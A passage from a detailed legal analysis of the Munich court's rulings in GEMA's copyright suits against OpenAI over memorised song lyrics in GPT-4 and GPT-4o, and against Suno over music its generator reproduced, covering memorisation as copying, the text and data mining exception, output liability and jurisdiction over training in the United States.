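The objection is stronger when applied to how often the models output the lyrics. An instruction to reproduce lyrics completely probably makes a model more likely to try, and somebody who repeats a prompt can submit the best result. The tests are therefore good evidence that the models contained the lyrics, but weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see them. The court relied on the simplicity of the questions and did not discuss the expert role separately.

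### Was the lawsuit an abuse?

OpenAI also accused GEMA of misusing its rights. It said GEMA's only aim was to force through an impermissible licence model, and that GEMA had deliberately picked a minor part of its repertoire to do so. OpenAI argued that a collecting society has no genuine interest in stopping anyone from using its works, since the law obliges it to license them. OpenAI also said GEMA's demands were so vague that it would have to consider withdrawing ChatGPT from Germany if the court granted them.

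According to the court's summary in paragraph 71 of the judgment, GEMA replied that it was carrying out its statutory task of managing its members' rights collectively and did not intend to enforce a particular licence model.

That is hard to reconcile with GEMA's public statements. In its questions and answers on the lawsuit, GEMA said that it wanted to establish a licence model in the market covering training, output and later uses, as its own model does. It repeated this for both lawsuits in the January 2025 version. On the day of the hearing, GEMA described its September 2024 model as a fair solution and then criticised OpenAI for not paying for lyrics. It said that it had started the lawsuits "to establish a duty of remuneration in the market". Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm outside the case, wrote when GEMA sued that the case was meant to help the new licence model gain acceptance.

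The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because GEMA was asking the court to rule that OpenAI needed permission, and it could leave the price for later. The word "particular" makes its reply defensible. Still, GEMA had published only one AI licence model, and it mentioned that model almost every time it spoke about the lawsuit.

The court rejected the accusation of abuse. It held that a collecting society has an interest both in granting licences and in stopping unlicensed use of its members' works. It noted GEMA's clarification that the licence model concerned musical songs, not these nine lyrics, and that GEMA had not offered OpenAI any particular model.

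OpenAI's argument would probably have failed even without that clarification. Rightsholders often sue because they want to be paid, and a collecting society that could never get an injunction would have little to bargain with. The court pointed out that OpenAI could avoid the ban by taking a licence.

But because GEMA told the court that its licence model was not about these lyrics, it can't easily present the judgment as approval of the model's 30 percent rate. It would also be awkward for GEMA to use that model to bill a chatbot provider for lyrics. OpenAI could therefore lose the case without finding out what a licence for "Atemlos" would cost.

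## What did the Munich court decide against OpenAI?

On 11 November 2025, LG München I held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained unlawful copies of all nine lyrics, and that OpenAI infringed copyright again when ChatGPT showed the lyrics to users. GEMA lost only a claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT credited to the real lyricists. OpenAI has appealed, so the judgment is not final.

The court divided the making and use of a language model into three phases, as a Hamburg court had done in a 2024 case about LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets. Much of the legal argument depends on the phase in which a copy is made.

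| Phase | What happens | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assembling the training data | The developer collects works and converts them into machine-readable text | The text and data mining exception can allow these copies, and GEMA did not challenge them |
| 2. Training | Software analyses the data and sets the model's parameters | Extracting information is lawful, but a memorised lyric is an infringing copy |
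| 3. Use | Users enter prompts and receive output | OpenAI is liable for lyrics that appear in answer to simple prompts |

The law professor Förster (2026) uses the same division in his slides on the case but calls the first phase "pre-training". Developers normally use that word for the main stage of training, which falls in the court's second phase, so readers who understand it that way will think the court allowed much more than it did.

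### Were the lyrics in the model?

OpenAI said that its models store no particular training text. It said the parameters reflect what a model has learned from the whole dataset about how tokens relate to one another, and the probability of a sequence of words arises only once somebody enters a prompt. It also said that researchers who speak of memorisation mean only that a model can generate text identical to its training data. It therefore denied that anyone could infer from ChatGPT's answers that a lyric was fixed inside the model, especially as the answers varied.

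GEMA replied that OpenAI was confusing the model with the step that follows it. It argued that the parameters stay fixed after training, so the same prompt always yields the same probabilities. Chance enters only when the system uses those probabilities to select a token, a step called decoding. For memorised passages, GEMA said, the probabilities are often close to 100 percent, so the lyric comes out nearly the same each time and only the chatbot's opening and closing remarks change. OpenAI countered that its technology had no separate decoding algorithm and that it kept adjusting the parameters after training.

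Published research is closer to GEMA's account. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe a trained model as a fixed probability distribution and attribute the variation in its output to decoding. Later adjustments change the parameters, but each version is fixed while people are using it.

The court did not have to choose between these descriptions. It defined memorisation as the complete incorporation of training data into the model's parameters, as opposed to the mere extraction of information. It said that comparing known training data with the output can prove memorisation if the prompts are simple and the text is long enough. OpenAI had conceded that it trained on the lyrics, GEMA's lawyers had used simple prompts, and the answers recognisably reproduced the lyrics. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be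 a coincidence.

The court did not say how long a match must be to count. According to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, computer scientists' rule of thumb is 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, matched exactly or almost exactly. Shorter matches can be stock phrases or words from the prompt. Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, published this note because people preparing copyright suits wanted to cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. The study counted matches as short as five words, collected from 100 answers for each excerpt, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the target text.

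GEMA's evidence was much better than that, but its quality varied by song. For "Über den Wolken", ChatGPT gave a verse and the chorus, over 70 words. The matching passage was 34 words for "Es schneit", 25 for "36 Grad" and 15 for "Männer". German words usually take more tokens than English ones, so the passages from "Es schneit" and "36 Grad" are nearer the threshold than they look. GEMA's lawyers also compared each answer with one named song, not with a whole library in which something was bound to match, so a chance match of 25 words is very unlikely. "Männer" is the weakest case, because all four lines begin with the word in the title.

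The court also concluded that the model's parameters contained the full lyrics. The passages it discussed for these four songs do not prove that, since a model that can reproduce a chorus may not have stored the verses. This gap in the evidence did not affect the result, because copyright also protects part of a work if that part is original in itself.

### Why parameters can be a copy

OpenAI argued that a model contains no copy of "Bochum" in the legal sense, even if it can output the lyrics. It said that a copy requires a physical fixation of the work, and that nobody can identify a set of data in the model that embodies this song. According to OpenAI, this distinguished language models from every earlier technology, since even a file scattered in fragments across a hard disk has fragments that can be identified. It added that a model has no defined procedure for reproducing the lyrics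 repeatedly.

The Munich court began with Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent reproduction "by any means and in any form". Germany's Federal Court of Justice defines a copy as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with equipment. The Munich court therefore had to find a physical fixation of the lyrics and a way to perceive them.

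The Munich court found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters. An MP3 file discards much of the original recording but is still a copy, as is a thumbnail of a photograph. The EU's Court of Justice has even applied the reproduction right to fragments that pass briefly through the memory of a satellite decoder. Since the right does not depend on the technology, the Munich judges saw no reason to exclude a lyric that exists only as probability values. It was enough for them that what the model derived from its training lets it generate likely sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyric.

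The judges also rejected the demand for an identifiable set of data. A progressive JPEG, a picture file that loads in stages, likewise scatters the information about an image throughout the file. Some legal scholars had taken the requirement from decisions of the EU court, which the judges reviewed. The main one concerns a Dutch cheese spread whose maker claimed copyright in its taste. The EU court refused protection because taste is subjective and variable, so nobody could say exactly what the protected work was. The Munich court convincingly read that case as being about what counts as a work, which is not in doubt for the words of "Bochum".

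Perception was easier to establish, because a user needs only a screen, the chatbot and a simple question. GEMA had also submitted further answers for every lyric to show that the results were repeatable. The court went further than the case required and said that a copy exists even if the work is hard to retrieve, or if retrieving it takes special knowledge such as full access to the parameters.

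The court did not decide how memorisation works in detail. It did not matter to the judges whether the model is described as storing a lyric or, in OpenAI's terms, reflecting learned patterns, as long as it can reproduce the lyric. New findings about how neural networks work internally are therefore less likely to undermine the ruling. But this approach also sets no threshold for how often, or how accurately, a model must reproduce a text before it contains a copy.

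### Why the text and data mining exception did not help

OpenAI's main fallback argument was the text and data mining exception. It argued that lawmakers wanted the exception to apply to AI training, so the exception must also cover any copies that training leaves in the model. It cited a 2018 European Commission paper on artificial intelligence and the directive's stated aim of helping people develop new applications and technologies. It compared the analysis of training data to reading a book, which requires no permission. As for the rule that data miners must delete their copies, OpenAI said any copies in a model would last only as long as the model was in operation.

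The court accepted the first half of this argument. It held that the exception applies to the training of AI models, and noted that the German government had named machine learning in its explanation of the law. This was an important win for AI companies, since GEMA had questioned whether the exception applied to models at all.

According to the court, the law allows this copying free of charge because mining takes only information that nobody owns, such as rules of syntax, common terms and the connections between meanings. The copies made beforehand only prepare for that analysis, so they do not harm an author's ability to earn money from the work. But a model that keeps the lyric itself contains more than such information, so the reason for the exception no longer applies.

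The wording of Article 4 of the 2019 directive supported the same conclusion. It allows copies made for the purposes of text and data mining, and a lyric in the finished parameters serves no further analysis. OpenAI had also insisted that its models were not designed to repeat training data, which weakened its defence here because it is hard to describe an unintended copy as one made for a purpose.

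The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. Doing so would leave authors with permanent copies of their work being made without payment, although the directive assumes that the exception does them only minimal harm. The court saw no reason to make songwriters bear the risk of memorisation, since the company that trains the model creates it.

### OpenAI's other defences

OpenAI also invoked the separate exception for scientific research, arguing that a non-profit parent had founded the group and still headed it. Under German law, an organisation with commercial aims qualifies only if it reinvests all its profits in research or works in the public interest under a state-recognised mandate. OpenAI had not claimed to do either.

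OpenAI then argued that the lyrics were incidental. The law lets a photographer publish a picture of a room even if a protected painting hangs in the background, and OpenAI said that nine lyrics were just as trivial next to its entire training dataset. The court replied that this rule requires a main work to which the protected work is incidental, and that OpenAI had not explained why a collection of crawled web pages should count as a main work.

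OpenAI's more serious argument was that the rightsholders had consented. The Federal Court of Justice has held that people who put pictures online without restrictions consent to the usual uses, including thumbnails in an image search. OpenAI argued that since 2018 the usual uses had included crawling for language models. GEMA denied that the rightsholders had ever put the lyrics online freely. The Munich court held that even if they had, this would not amount to consent, because authors did not have to expect AI training, let alone a permanent copy inside a model. OpenAI itself had called the repetition of training data a "rare bug", which is not a usual use that authors would normally consent to.

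OpenAI also argued that withdrawing ChatGPT from Germany would hurt education, research and the economy. The court said that it could consider the interests of third parties only indirectly, and that other companies offered the same technology. It also refused OpenAI's request for at least six months to adapt. OpenAI had said it needed six months to train a new model, and it had known about the infringements since GEMA's warning letter a year earlier.

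Finally, OpenAI wanted to pay compensation instead of stopping. German law allows this if the infringer is not at fault and would otherwise suffer disproportionate harm. The court found OpenAI at least negligent. In 2021, researchers had extracted more than 600 passages of training data word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI had confirmed the matches, and one of the researchers worked there. The judges acknowledged that no higher court had settled the legal question and that scholars had no prevailing view. But they held that a company in that position has to expect that it might lose, and OpenAI did not say that it had taken legal advice.

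### Who answers for the output?

GEMA's second set of claims concerned ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered each answer a new and independent creation for which the user was responsible. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI treated the user as the creator of the answer because it responds to the user's prompt.

The court first had to decide whether answers full of invented lines still contained the protected lyrics. Under EU law, this depends on whether the work's original elements remain recognisable, not on the overall impression. For the four songs with shorter matching passages, the judges examined the passages for original elements. In "36 Grad" they pointed to the paired rhymes and the reversal of a familiar saying about life being hard. In "Männer" they found an original tension between outward strength and inner fragility. They concluded that these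 passages remained recognisable despite the invented lines around them.

Showing a lyric makes two copies, one in the working memory of the user's device and one in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. Under German law, the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings it about, and OpenAI argued that this was the user. The court disagreed because OpenAI had selected the training data, designed the models' architecture, trained the models and was responsible for the memorisation. It held that OpenAI therefore had control over the act (Tatherrschaft, a concept from criminal law), and that a user who merely triggers the output with a question does not take that control away.

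OpenAI had compared itself to online radio recorders and sales platforms, which German courts treat more leniently. Users of a radio recorder decide what to record and the company supplies only the machine, while sellers on a platform write their own offers. The judges rejected both comparisons because OpenAI determines what its models contain.

OpenAI may not be liable when a user takes control of the output by provoking it, as in OpenAI's prompt with 13 puzzles. The court did not define this limit precisely, and its judgment gives little guidance on the many harder cases between that prompt and a plain question, such as when a user pastes in half a song and asks for the rest.

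The court also found that OpenAI had infringed the making-available right. OpenAI had objected that there is no finished lyric for users to retrieve and that chance affects what they get. The court answered that this right does not require a stored copy and that the possibility of access is enough. Anyone with an internet connection could ask ChatGPT for the lyrics at any time, even without an account. This reasoning is sound for a chorus that ChatGPT reproduces reliably, but less convincing for a text it gets right only occasionally, because the user then has no dependable access to the work.

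The court found that the remaining exceptions did not apply. Quotation requires someone to engage with the quoted work, and pastiche, a form of artistic imitation, requires an artistic response to it. The court considered a language model incapable of either. The private copying exception covers only natural persons, so OpenAI's companies could not rely on it.

### The claim that GEMA lost

GEMA also asked the court to forbid OpenAI from naming the lyricists as authors of the garbled versions. It argued that falsely attributing words to a real person violates the general right of personality, which protects reputation and identity.

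The claim failed for "36 Grad" and "Junge" because ChatGPT had credited the bands 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte, not the lyricists. For the other songs, the court held that this right protects authors against having other people's works attributed to them. ChatGPT's versions were still adaptations of the lyricists' own works, which was why GEMA had won its copyright claims. The wrong credits affected only the lyricists' professional lives, and the judges saw no serious consequences such as stigmatisation.

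GEMA's alternative argument relied on the author's right to decide how their name appears on a work. The court saw no need for this argument because OpenAI may not use the altered lyrics with or without a name. For much the same reason, it left open whether the changes unlawfully distorted the lyrics.

The attribution claim that GEMA lost could matter again if OpenAI ever takes a licence. The court noted that a separate claim about attribution becomes relevant when authors have to tolerate an altered version of their work, for instance because they have granted rights in it. A lyricist whose words ChatGPT used lawfully but inaccurately might then have to bring that claim.

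### What the court ordered

The orders bind both the Irish and the American company. GEMA can enforce most of them while the appeal is pending if it puts up security in case OpenAI wins.

| Order | Terms | Security for early enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop copying the nine lyrics in language models | Fine of up to €250,000 per breach, or detention of up to six months | €200,000 |
| Stop copying the lyrics and making them available in chatbot output | The same | €200,000 |
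| Disclose the extent of the use and the revenue from it | From 30 November 2022 for the American company and 14 December 2023 for the Irish one | €40,000 |
| Pay damages | The court established liability but set no amount | None stated |
| Pay for publication of the ruling | A quarter page in the weekend edition of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, once the judgment is final | €20,000 |
| Reimburse GEMA's fees for the warning letter | €4,620.70 plus interest | 110 percent of the sum enforced |
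| Bear the costs of the lawsuit | OpenAI 80 percent, GEMA 20 percent | 110 percent of the sum enforced |

The fines would go to the state, not to GEMA, and a court would have to impose them separately after a breach. GEMA bears a share of the costs because it lost on the attribution claim. The court valued the justified part of the warning letter at €480,000 instead of €600,000, a reduction of 20 percent.

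OpenAI had asked for far more security, based on the profits it would lose if it had to switch off its models for about 18 months, until the appeal court ruled. The judges thought that at most six months could count, since OpenAI could train a new model in that time. They also found the claimed loss unsupported, because OpenAI had stated a percentage of its margin on subscriptions without offering evidence.

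### What the ban means for later models

The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025 and presented GPT-5 in August, three months before the judgment. The ban still had a purpose because, under German law, an infringer that stops is still presumed likely to infringe again unless it signs the kind of promise GEMA had requested in its warning letter.

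The ban also extends beyond GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It forbids OpenAI to copy the lyrics in "language models" without GEMA's consent, and names those two as the models in which this happened. German courts generally apply such an injunction to any later act that is the same in substance. When OpenAI complained that the wording was vague, the judges replied that the company could be expected to work out from the documented infringements whether another act fell under the ban. A newer model that has memorised "Atemlos" would therefore probably breach the ban, though memorising other songs would not, because the order covers only these nine lyrics.

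Complying could be difficult. A filter that stops ChatGPT from printing the lyrics would satisfy the ban on output, but the copy in the model is a separate infringement and would remain. OpenAI told the court that no known method can remove a particular text from a trained model. Its remaining options are to train a new model that does not memorise the lyrics, keep the old one out of Germany, or get a licence. GEMA had suggested removing duplicates from the training data more thoroughly, since repetition encourages memorisation.

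A filter would also make a breach harder to prove, because the simple questions GEMA used to win its case would no longer produce the lyrics. Cooper describes another method, in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and got it to produce *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. The Munich court's broad definition of a copy would allow such evidence, since it does not require easy retrieval. But GEMA would then be relying on the part of the court's reasoning that went furthest beyond the facts of the case.

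### What the court did not decide

The court held that the text and data mining exception applies to AI training in principle and covers the copies needed to assemble the data. A developer can still train on a song without paying if it has lawful access to the words, nobody has validly reserved the rights and the model does not memorise the lyrics. *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, a summary of the case by the law firm Härting, wrongly concludes that training itself now requires a licence. The decision relates only to the nine lyrics, as the European Audiovisual Observatory pointed out.

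The misreading has some basis in the judgment, however. In paragraph 209, the judges said that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Elsewhere they noted that researchers had found no complete way to stop models from generating such content. Together, the two statements come close to a general licence requirement.

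But the court did not take them together. It never found that memorisation is unavoidable for every protected work, and it did not need paragraph 209 to decide the case, because GEMA had not challenged the copying that went into the training data. The paragraph also fits badly with the court's own three phases, because if the mere risk of memorisation in phase 2 made the whole training unlawful, the permission in phase 1 would allow very little. GEMA can cite the passage in negotiations, though an AI company can fairly call it an aside.

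The court ordered OpenAI to disclose its revenue so that GEMA could later calculate its damages. It did not set a licence fee or approve GEMA's 30 percent. None of the sums in the judgment is a price for using a lyric. The €250,000 is the upper limit of a fine, and the €200,000 is money that GEMA would have to put up.

### Is memorisation really copying?

German scholars disagreed before the ruling about whether a model can contain a copy of a text it has memorised, and the court openly sided with those who say it can. It took the JPEG comparison from Pesch and Böhme, who had argued in 2023 that a model can hold a copy even if only someone with full access to the parameters can retrieve it. It also cited Sesing-Wagenpfeil, who describes a memorised text as a path that training has marked out strongly enough for the model to follow. For the opposing side, it cited a commentary by Raue, who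 rejects such a broad view of what counts as perceptible, and an article by Leistner and Antoine on whether a copy must be a distinct object.

Criticism has continued, mostly with reference to American law. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) names the GEMA ruling as one that relied heavily on computer science. Haviv and colleagues accept that a model holds information about its training data but deny that this makes it a copy, because courts assessing earlier digital technologies looked at whether people could retrieve the work. People can open a PDF or play an MP3 with standard software. An encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to contains just as much information, but in their view it is arguably not a copy.

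Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting text from a model is an unreliable procedure, unlike opening a file, and that the person doing it often contributes knowledge of the answer, for example by entering passages from *The Great Gatsby* to obtain more of the book. They compare it to studies that reconstruct pictures from brain scans. The scans contain information about what somebody saw, but nobody would say that the person's brain contains a copy of the picture. They would therefore assess the model's output rather than its internals.

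Lemley and Cooper reply that the comparison with brain scans fails because a separate system draws the picture from the scan, whereas a language model produces the text itself. They argue that when a text appears only after certain prompts, it is because the text is hard to extract, not because the prompt supplied it, and that properly designed experiments rule out the prompt as the source. Neither author is a neutral outsider, since Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented AI companies in American copyright cases, and Cooper co-wrote an article on memorisation that the Munich court relied on.

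Their reply is better for GEMA's nine lyrics, because the lawyers supplied only a title and an ordinary question, about as much as someone needs to open a file. The encrypted PDF example is instead a good objection to the court's remark that a text counts as copied even if extracting it requires full access to the model's parameters.

Lemley and Cooper do not go as far as the Munich court, though. They expect American courts to take a functional approach, treating a model as a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this the likely result under current law, but not a satisfying one. ChatGPT's version of "Atemlos" would probably meet that test, but a lyric that only a specialist could recover after thousands of attempts probably would not.

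Their experiments show that how much text a model reproduces depends on the individual work. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. It generated nearly the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2 percent match. The result was the same every time because their decoding method involved no randomness. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models hold only general patterns of language. When they tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the model wrote plausible prose of its own and reproduced none of the book.

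A court that follows the Munich reasoning must determine for each song whether the model has memorised it, and the answer may differ between two versions of the same model. This is awkward for a society that represents millions of works. GEMA estimates that at least 1 percent of the training data is memorised, which is within the range of 0.1 to 10 percent that Lemley and Cooper mention. They warn that such figures depend on the model, the data and the extraction method.

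The consequences extend well beyond ChatGPT. If a model's parameters contain copies of the songs it has memorised, everyone who copies the parameters also copies those songs. Lemley and Cooper point out that a company that downloads an open model such as Llama to its own server could then infringe copyright in every work the model has memorised, even if nobody ever uses it to generate any of their text.

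## What did GEMA's second case, against Suno, add?

GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI was about lyrics, but its second case was about music, which earns GEMA most of its money. The defendant, Suno, is an American company whose AI system turns written instructions into finished songs. On 31 July 2026, the chamber that had ruled against OpenAI largely sided with GEMA again, in LG München I (2026). It held that Suno's models contained copies of six pieces of music and that Suno infringed copyright by offering them to users. It also ruled on Suno's copying in the United States, an issue GEMA had left out of the OpenAI case, and decided under American law that the copying was not fair use.

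### Why Suno?

In its statement on the judgment, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA called licensing playable music its core activity. Suno competes directly with that business, while a chatbot that prints lyrics is peripheral to it.

Suno released a test version in July 2023 and had more than ten million users by May 2024. Registered users can make ten songs a day for free, for non-commercial use. Subscribers get 500 songs a month for $10 or 2,000 for $30, at most two cents a song, and may use them commercially. All of Suno's income from these subscriptions comes from generating music, unlike a chatbot's income.

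According to GEMA, Suno did not respond to repeated requests to take a licence. GEMA had started preparing early. One of the two dates on its special agreement with Kristina Bach for this case is 19 September 2024, the day GEMA presented its licence model. GEMA sent Suno a warning letter on 17 January 2025 and sued four days later. It did not add the claim about training in the United States until October 2025, three weeks after the OpenAI hearing.

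### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA again chose hits: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", which was already in the OpenAI case, Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", Alphaville's "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". This time GEMA claimed rights only in the music, not the lyrics.

Even for six songs, GEMA had difficulty with the paperwork. The composer of "Daddy Cool" had died, so his daughter and his former manager signed for him, and the court heard a witness on whether their power of attorney was valid. One of Alphaville's three songwriters did not sign. Pérez Prado wrote the original "Mambo No. 5", and his heir did not sign either, so for that song GEMA sued only over the chorus that Bega and a co-writer had added. GEMA was still collecting signatures in the week before the hearing on 9 March 2026. The court upheld GEMA's right to sue, but again only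 on the basis of special agreements.

To produce the evidence, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style into versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt several times for each song and submitted the output that showed the infringement most clearly.

| Song | Style entered | Prompts | What the output kept | What it changed |
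|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | Key, tempo and nearly the whole chorus melody | No intro, a few different notes and chords |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s synth pop, male voices | 124 | Every note of the verse melody | Simpler synthesiser riffs |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | Question-and-answer pattern of verse and chorus | Some notes and chords, keyboard instead of guitar |
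| "Forever Young" | 80s synth pop, male voices | 12 | Verse melody, apart from one note | Beat twice as fast, no trumpet solo |
| "Rasputin" | Late 70s disco | 8 | Rhythm of verse and chorus | Chorus melody and harmony, most instruments missing |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 | Melody and alternating bass | Some notes a semitone lower |

Suno objected that GEMA had provoked these results through 338 targeted attempts over months. It said that a lyric's syllables and stresses fix the rhythm and largely shape the melody, and that its terms forbid users to enter other people's lyrics.

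The court replied that the same words can be set to completely different tunes, as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. A lyric influences where the stresses fall, but it contains no pitches, chords or tempo. Repeating a prompt does not steer the model either, because every attempt starts from the same probabilities. The court also cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study in which Roh and colleagues gave Suno nonsense texts that sounded like famous lyrics, and Suno still produced music very close to the originals.

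This is good evidence that the songs were in the model, because nobody can get the melody of "Forever Young" from its lyrics unless the melody is stored somewhere. Suno's own explanation also supported GEMA. Suno told the court that a model trained on several versions of a song learns strong links between the song's title or lyrics and its musical features, so a prompt with those details leads to similar music.

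The tests are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA probably chose its version of "Atemlos" from about 350. GEMA said other attempts had infringed too, but it didn't submit those recordings for the six songs, and it later lost one of its claims as a result.

### How the court compared the music

This time GEMA had to argue about when two tunes are too similar. The judges played all the originals and outputs aloud at the hearing and studied transcriptions from both sides' experts. They considered themselves average listeners and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert.

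Suno argued that none of the six pieces was original enough for copyright. The court disagreed, and Suno's own expert had found some original elements in five of them. As with the lyrics, the judges then asked whether each piece's creative elements were recognisable in the output.

In "Atemlos", for example, the court pointed to melody, harmony and structure. Each section is more intense than the one before, and the chorus starts on a high note and then descends. The phrases end on a G sharp minor chord where listeners to this kind of music would expect a major one. The output shares all of these features. Its verse has the same rhythm as the original and lacks one chord change, which the judges thought hardly affected the sound.

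"Rasputin" was a harder case. Part of its verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", which anyone may use. The court therefore found the originality mainly in the combination of that verse with a new chorus that moves from B minor to B major. Suno's version moves to D major instead, and its chorus has a different melody that would fit underneath the original as a second voice. The court still considered the song recognisable because the rhythm is identical and the contrast between verse and chorus remains.

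The judges had doubts only about "Daddy Cool", which they discussed separately before reaching the same result as for the other songs. Their reasoning is very convincing for "Forever Young", where the tunes match almost note for note. For "Rasputin", it relies heavily on rhythm and structure, and another court could easily decide differently.

### A copy on German servers

Suno's system combines a transformer and a diffusion model. The transformer is the type of model behind ChatGPT, but here each token describes a slice of sound 10 to 50 milliseconds long, including its volume and timbre. Developers train the diffusion model by adding noise to recordings and teaching it to recognise that noise. The trained model then produces clean sound by removing noise step by step.

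Turning sound into tokens discards detail, so Suno argued that nobody could reconstruct a recording from its model. It also argued that the parameters did not have room for even 1 percent of the training data, and pointed out that no device plays parameters. The court answered that only six songs mattered, not the whole training set, and that users could hear them by typing a prompt. It repeated its view from the OpenAI case that a memorised work is a copy. It added that for music the match need not be exact, because people can hardly hear the discarded details.

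German law applies only to copies in Germany. Suno had a copy there because it ran its model on edge servers, which are machines placed close to users to shorten waiting times, and some of them were in Germany. After the hearing, Suno said that it no longer kept the model there. The court disregarded this because it came too late, and in any case Suno had not signed the usual promise to stop.

The court held that the text and data mining exception did not apply because, as in the OpenAI case, keeping a song in the model does not serve further analysis. Suno also made a new argument based on the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Suno said these requirements would make no sense if providers also needed licences. The court held that the Act does not change copyright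 law and that the summaries are meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

The court also repeated its remark from the OpenAI case about training when developers cannot prevent memorisation, again without finding that they can't.

### Music ripped from YouTube

The court in the Suno case gave another reason why the exception did not apply, based on how Suno got the music. Suno said it took the six songs only from YouTube, between early 2023 and the first half of 2024. It used stream-ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of something a website offers only for streaming.

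YouTube tries to prevent this with a "rolling cipher". Each video has a visible address for the page where people watch it and a hidden address for the file. YouTube generates the hidden address with a complex algorithm that it changes often. Suno got around this protection, downloaded the files and combined them with titles, genres and lyrics from other websites.

The exception requires lawful access to the work. Suno could argue that it had lawful access, since anyone may listen to "Daddy Cool" on YouTube for free. In its arguments on American law, Suno said the cipher controls copying, not access. But the court treated access to the downloadable file as separate from permission to listen. It held that the cipher is an effective protection measure even though Suno defeated it, because a measure that nobody could defeat would need no legal protection.

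This could apply more widely than the finding on memorisation, because if a developer in Germany rips its training data from YouTube, the exception does not cover even the first copies, whether or not the model memorises anything. Developers who get their music in other ways are unaffected. It also made little difference to Suno's own downloads, because Suno trained in the United States, where the German exception does not apply.

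The court did not have to decide whether GEMA or YouTube had validly reserved the use of the songs. Neither case has resolved that dispute.

### The claim that failed

GEMA lost its claim that Suno had infringed the making-available right. This right requires that users can choose when to hear a song, and the court held that a user who may need 176 attempts to get "Atemlos" cannot do so. GEMA could have shown that Suno reproduced the songs more reliably, but it had not submitted its other recordings. The law firm CMS wrongly reports that GEMA won on this point.

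In the OpenAI case, the court had found that ChatGPT did infringe this right, but it had not examined how often ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics correctly. The Suno judgment is more careful, and OpenAI could use it to argue that occasional reproduction is not enough to infringe the right.

GEMA's loss on that point hardly helped Suno, because GEMA could fall back on the broader right that EU law gives authors to communicate their works to the public. German courts recognise this right even where the Copyright Act does not name the specific use. The court held that Suno infringed it both by offering the model and through the output. It was enough that many people could get the songs. Suno had 2.2 million visitors in October 2024, so some would get them even if only one attempt in 176 succeeded.

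Suno said its users were responsible for what they generated. The court rejected this for much the same reasons as in the OpenAI case. It added that Suno must have known what people were doing, because YouTube had step-by-step videos on making cover versions with Suno. Suno pointed to its filter for copyrighted lyrics, but GEMA said the filter did not exist when GEMA sued. In February 2025, a few weeks after the lawsuit began, a Reddit user complained that Suno had started to reject original lyrics.

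Suno also claimed the protection that EU law gives to hosting services for their users' content. The court rejected this claim because the recordings were Suno's own content. Finally, Suno argued that the copies on the German edge servers were lawful temporary copies because they lasted only a few minutes. The court rejected this too, holding that the copies had economic value of their own because they let customers listen while a song was still being generated.

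### How a Munich court came to judge training in America

Unusually, a German court ruled on what Suno, an American company, did in America. It based its jurisdiction on section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act, which normally requires a collecting society to sue where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. If that would mean suing the same infringer in several courts, the society can bring all its claims in one of them.

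The rule dates from the 1960s, and lawmakers had much smaller infringers in mind. Their example was an organiser who travels from town to town and plays music without paying. The rule let the society sue this organiser once instead of in every town.

When no treaty applies, German courts generally use their rules on local venue to decide international jurisdiction too, and the Munich court used section 131 this way. Because Suno had infringed copyright in Germany, GEMA could add its claims about America. Suno argued that the section was never meant to cover purely foreign acts and that this use of it violated international law. The court replied that the wording doesn't require every infringement to take place in Germany, and that international law strictly limits only the enforcement of judgments abroad, not the power to hear a case. It found the links to Germany close enough because GEMA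 and most of the songwriters are German and the training was closely connected with the infringements in Germany.

The wording allows this reading, but a technology company on another continent is very different from a travelling organiser. Higher courts could reasonably conclude that lawmakers only wanted to save GEMA from having to file several lawsuits within Germany.

Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* points out that only collecting societies can use this route, and only if they also have a German case. A songwriter or a record label could not rely on section 131. The court used this restriction to defend its decision. Because collecting societies act for many rightsholders and are closely regulated, it did not expect German courts to end up hearing everyone's disputes about foreign training.

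Although the court has the power to decide the case, German authorities cannot enforce its ruling in the United States without American consent if Suno refuses to comply there.

### Was the training fair use?

The court applied American copyright law to the training because it took place in the United States. The court refused to appoint an expert on that law and did its own research, partly in the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich.

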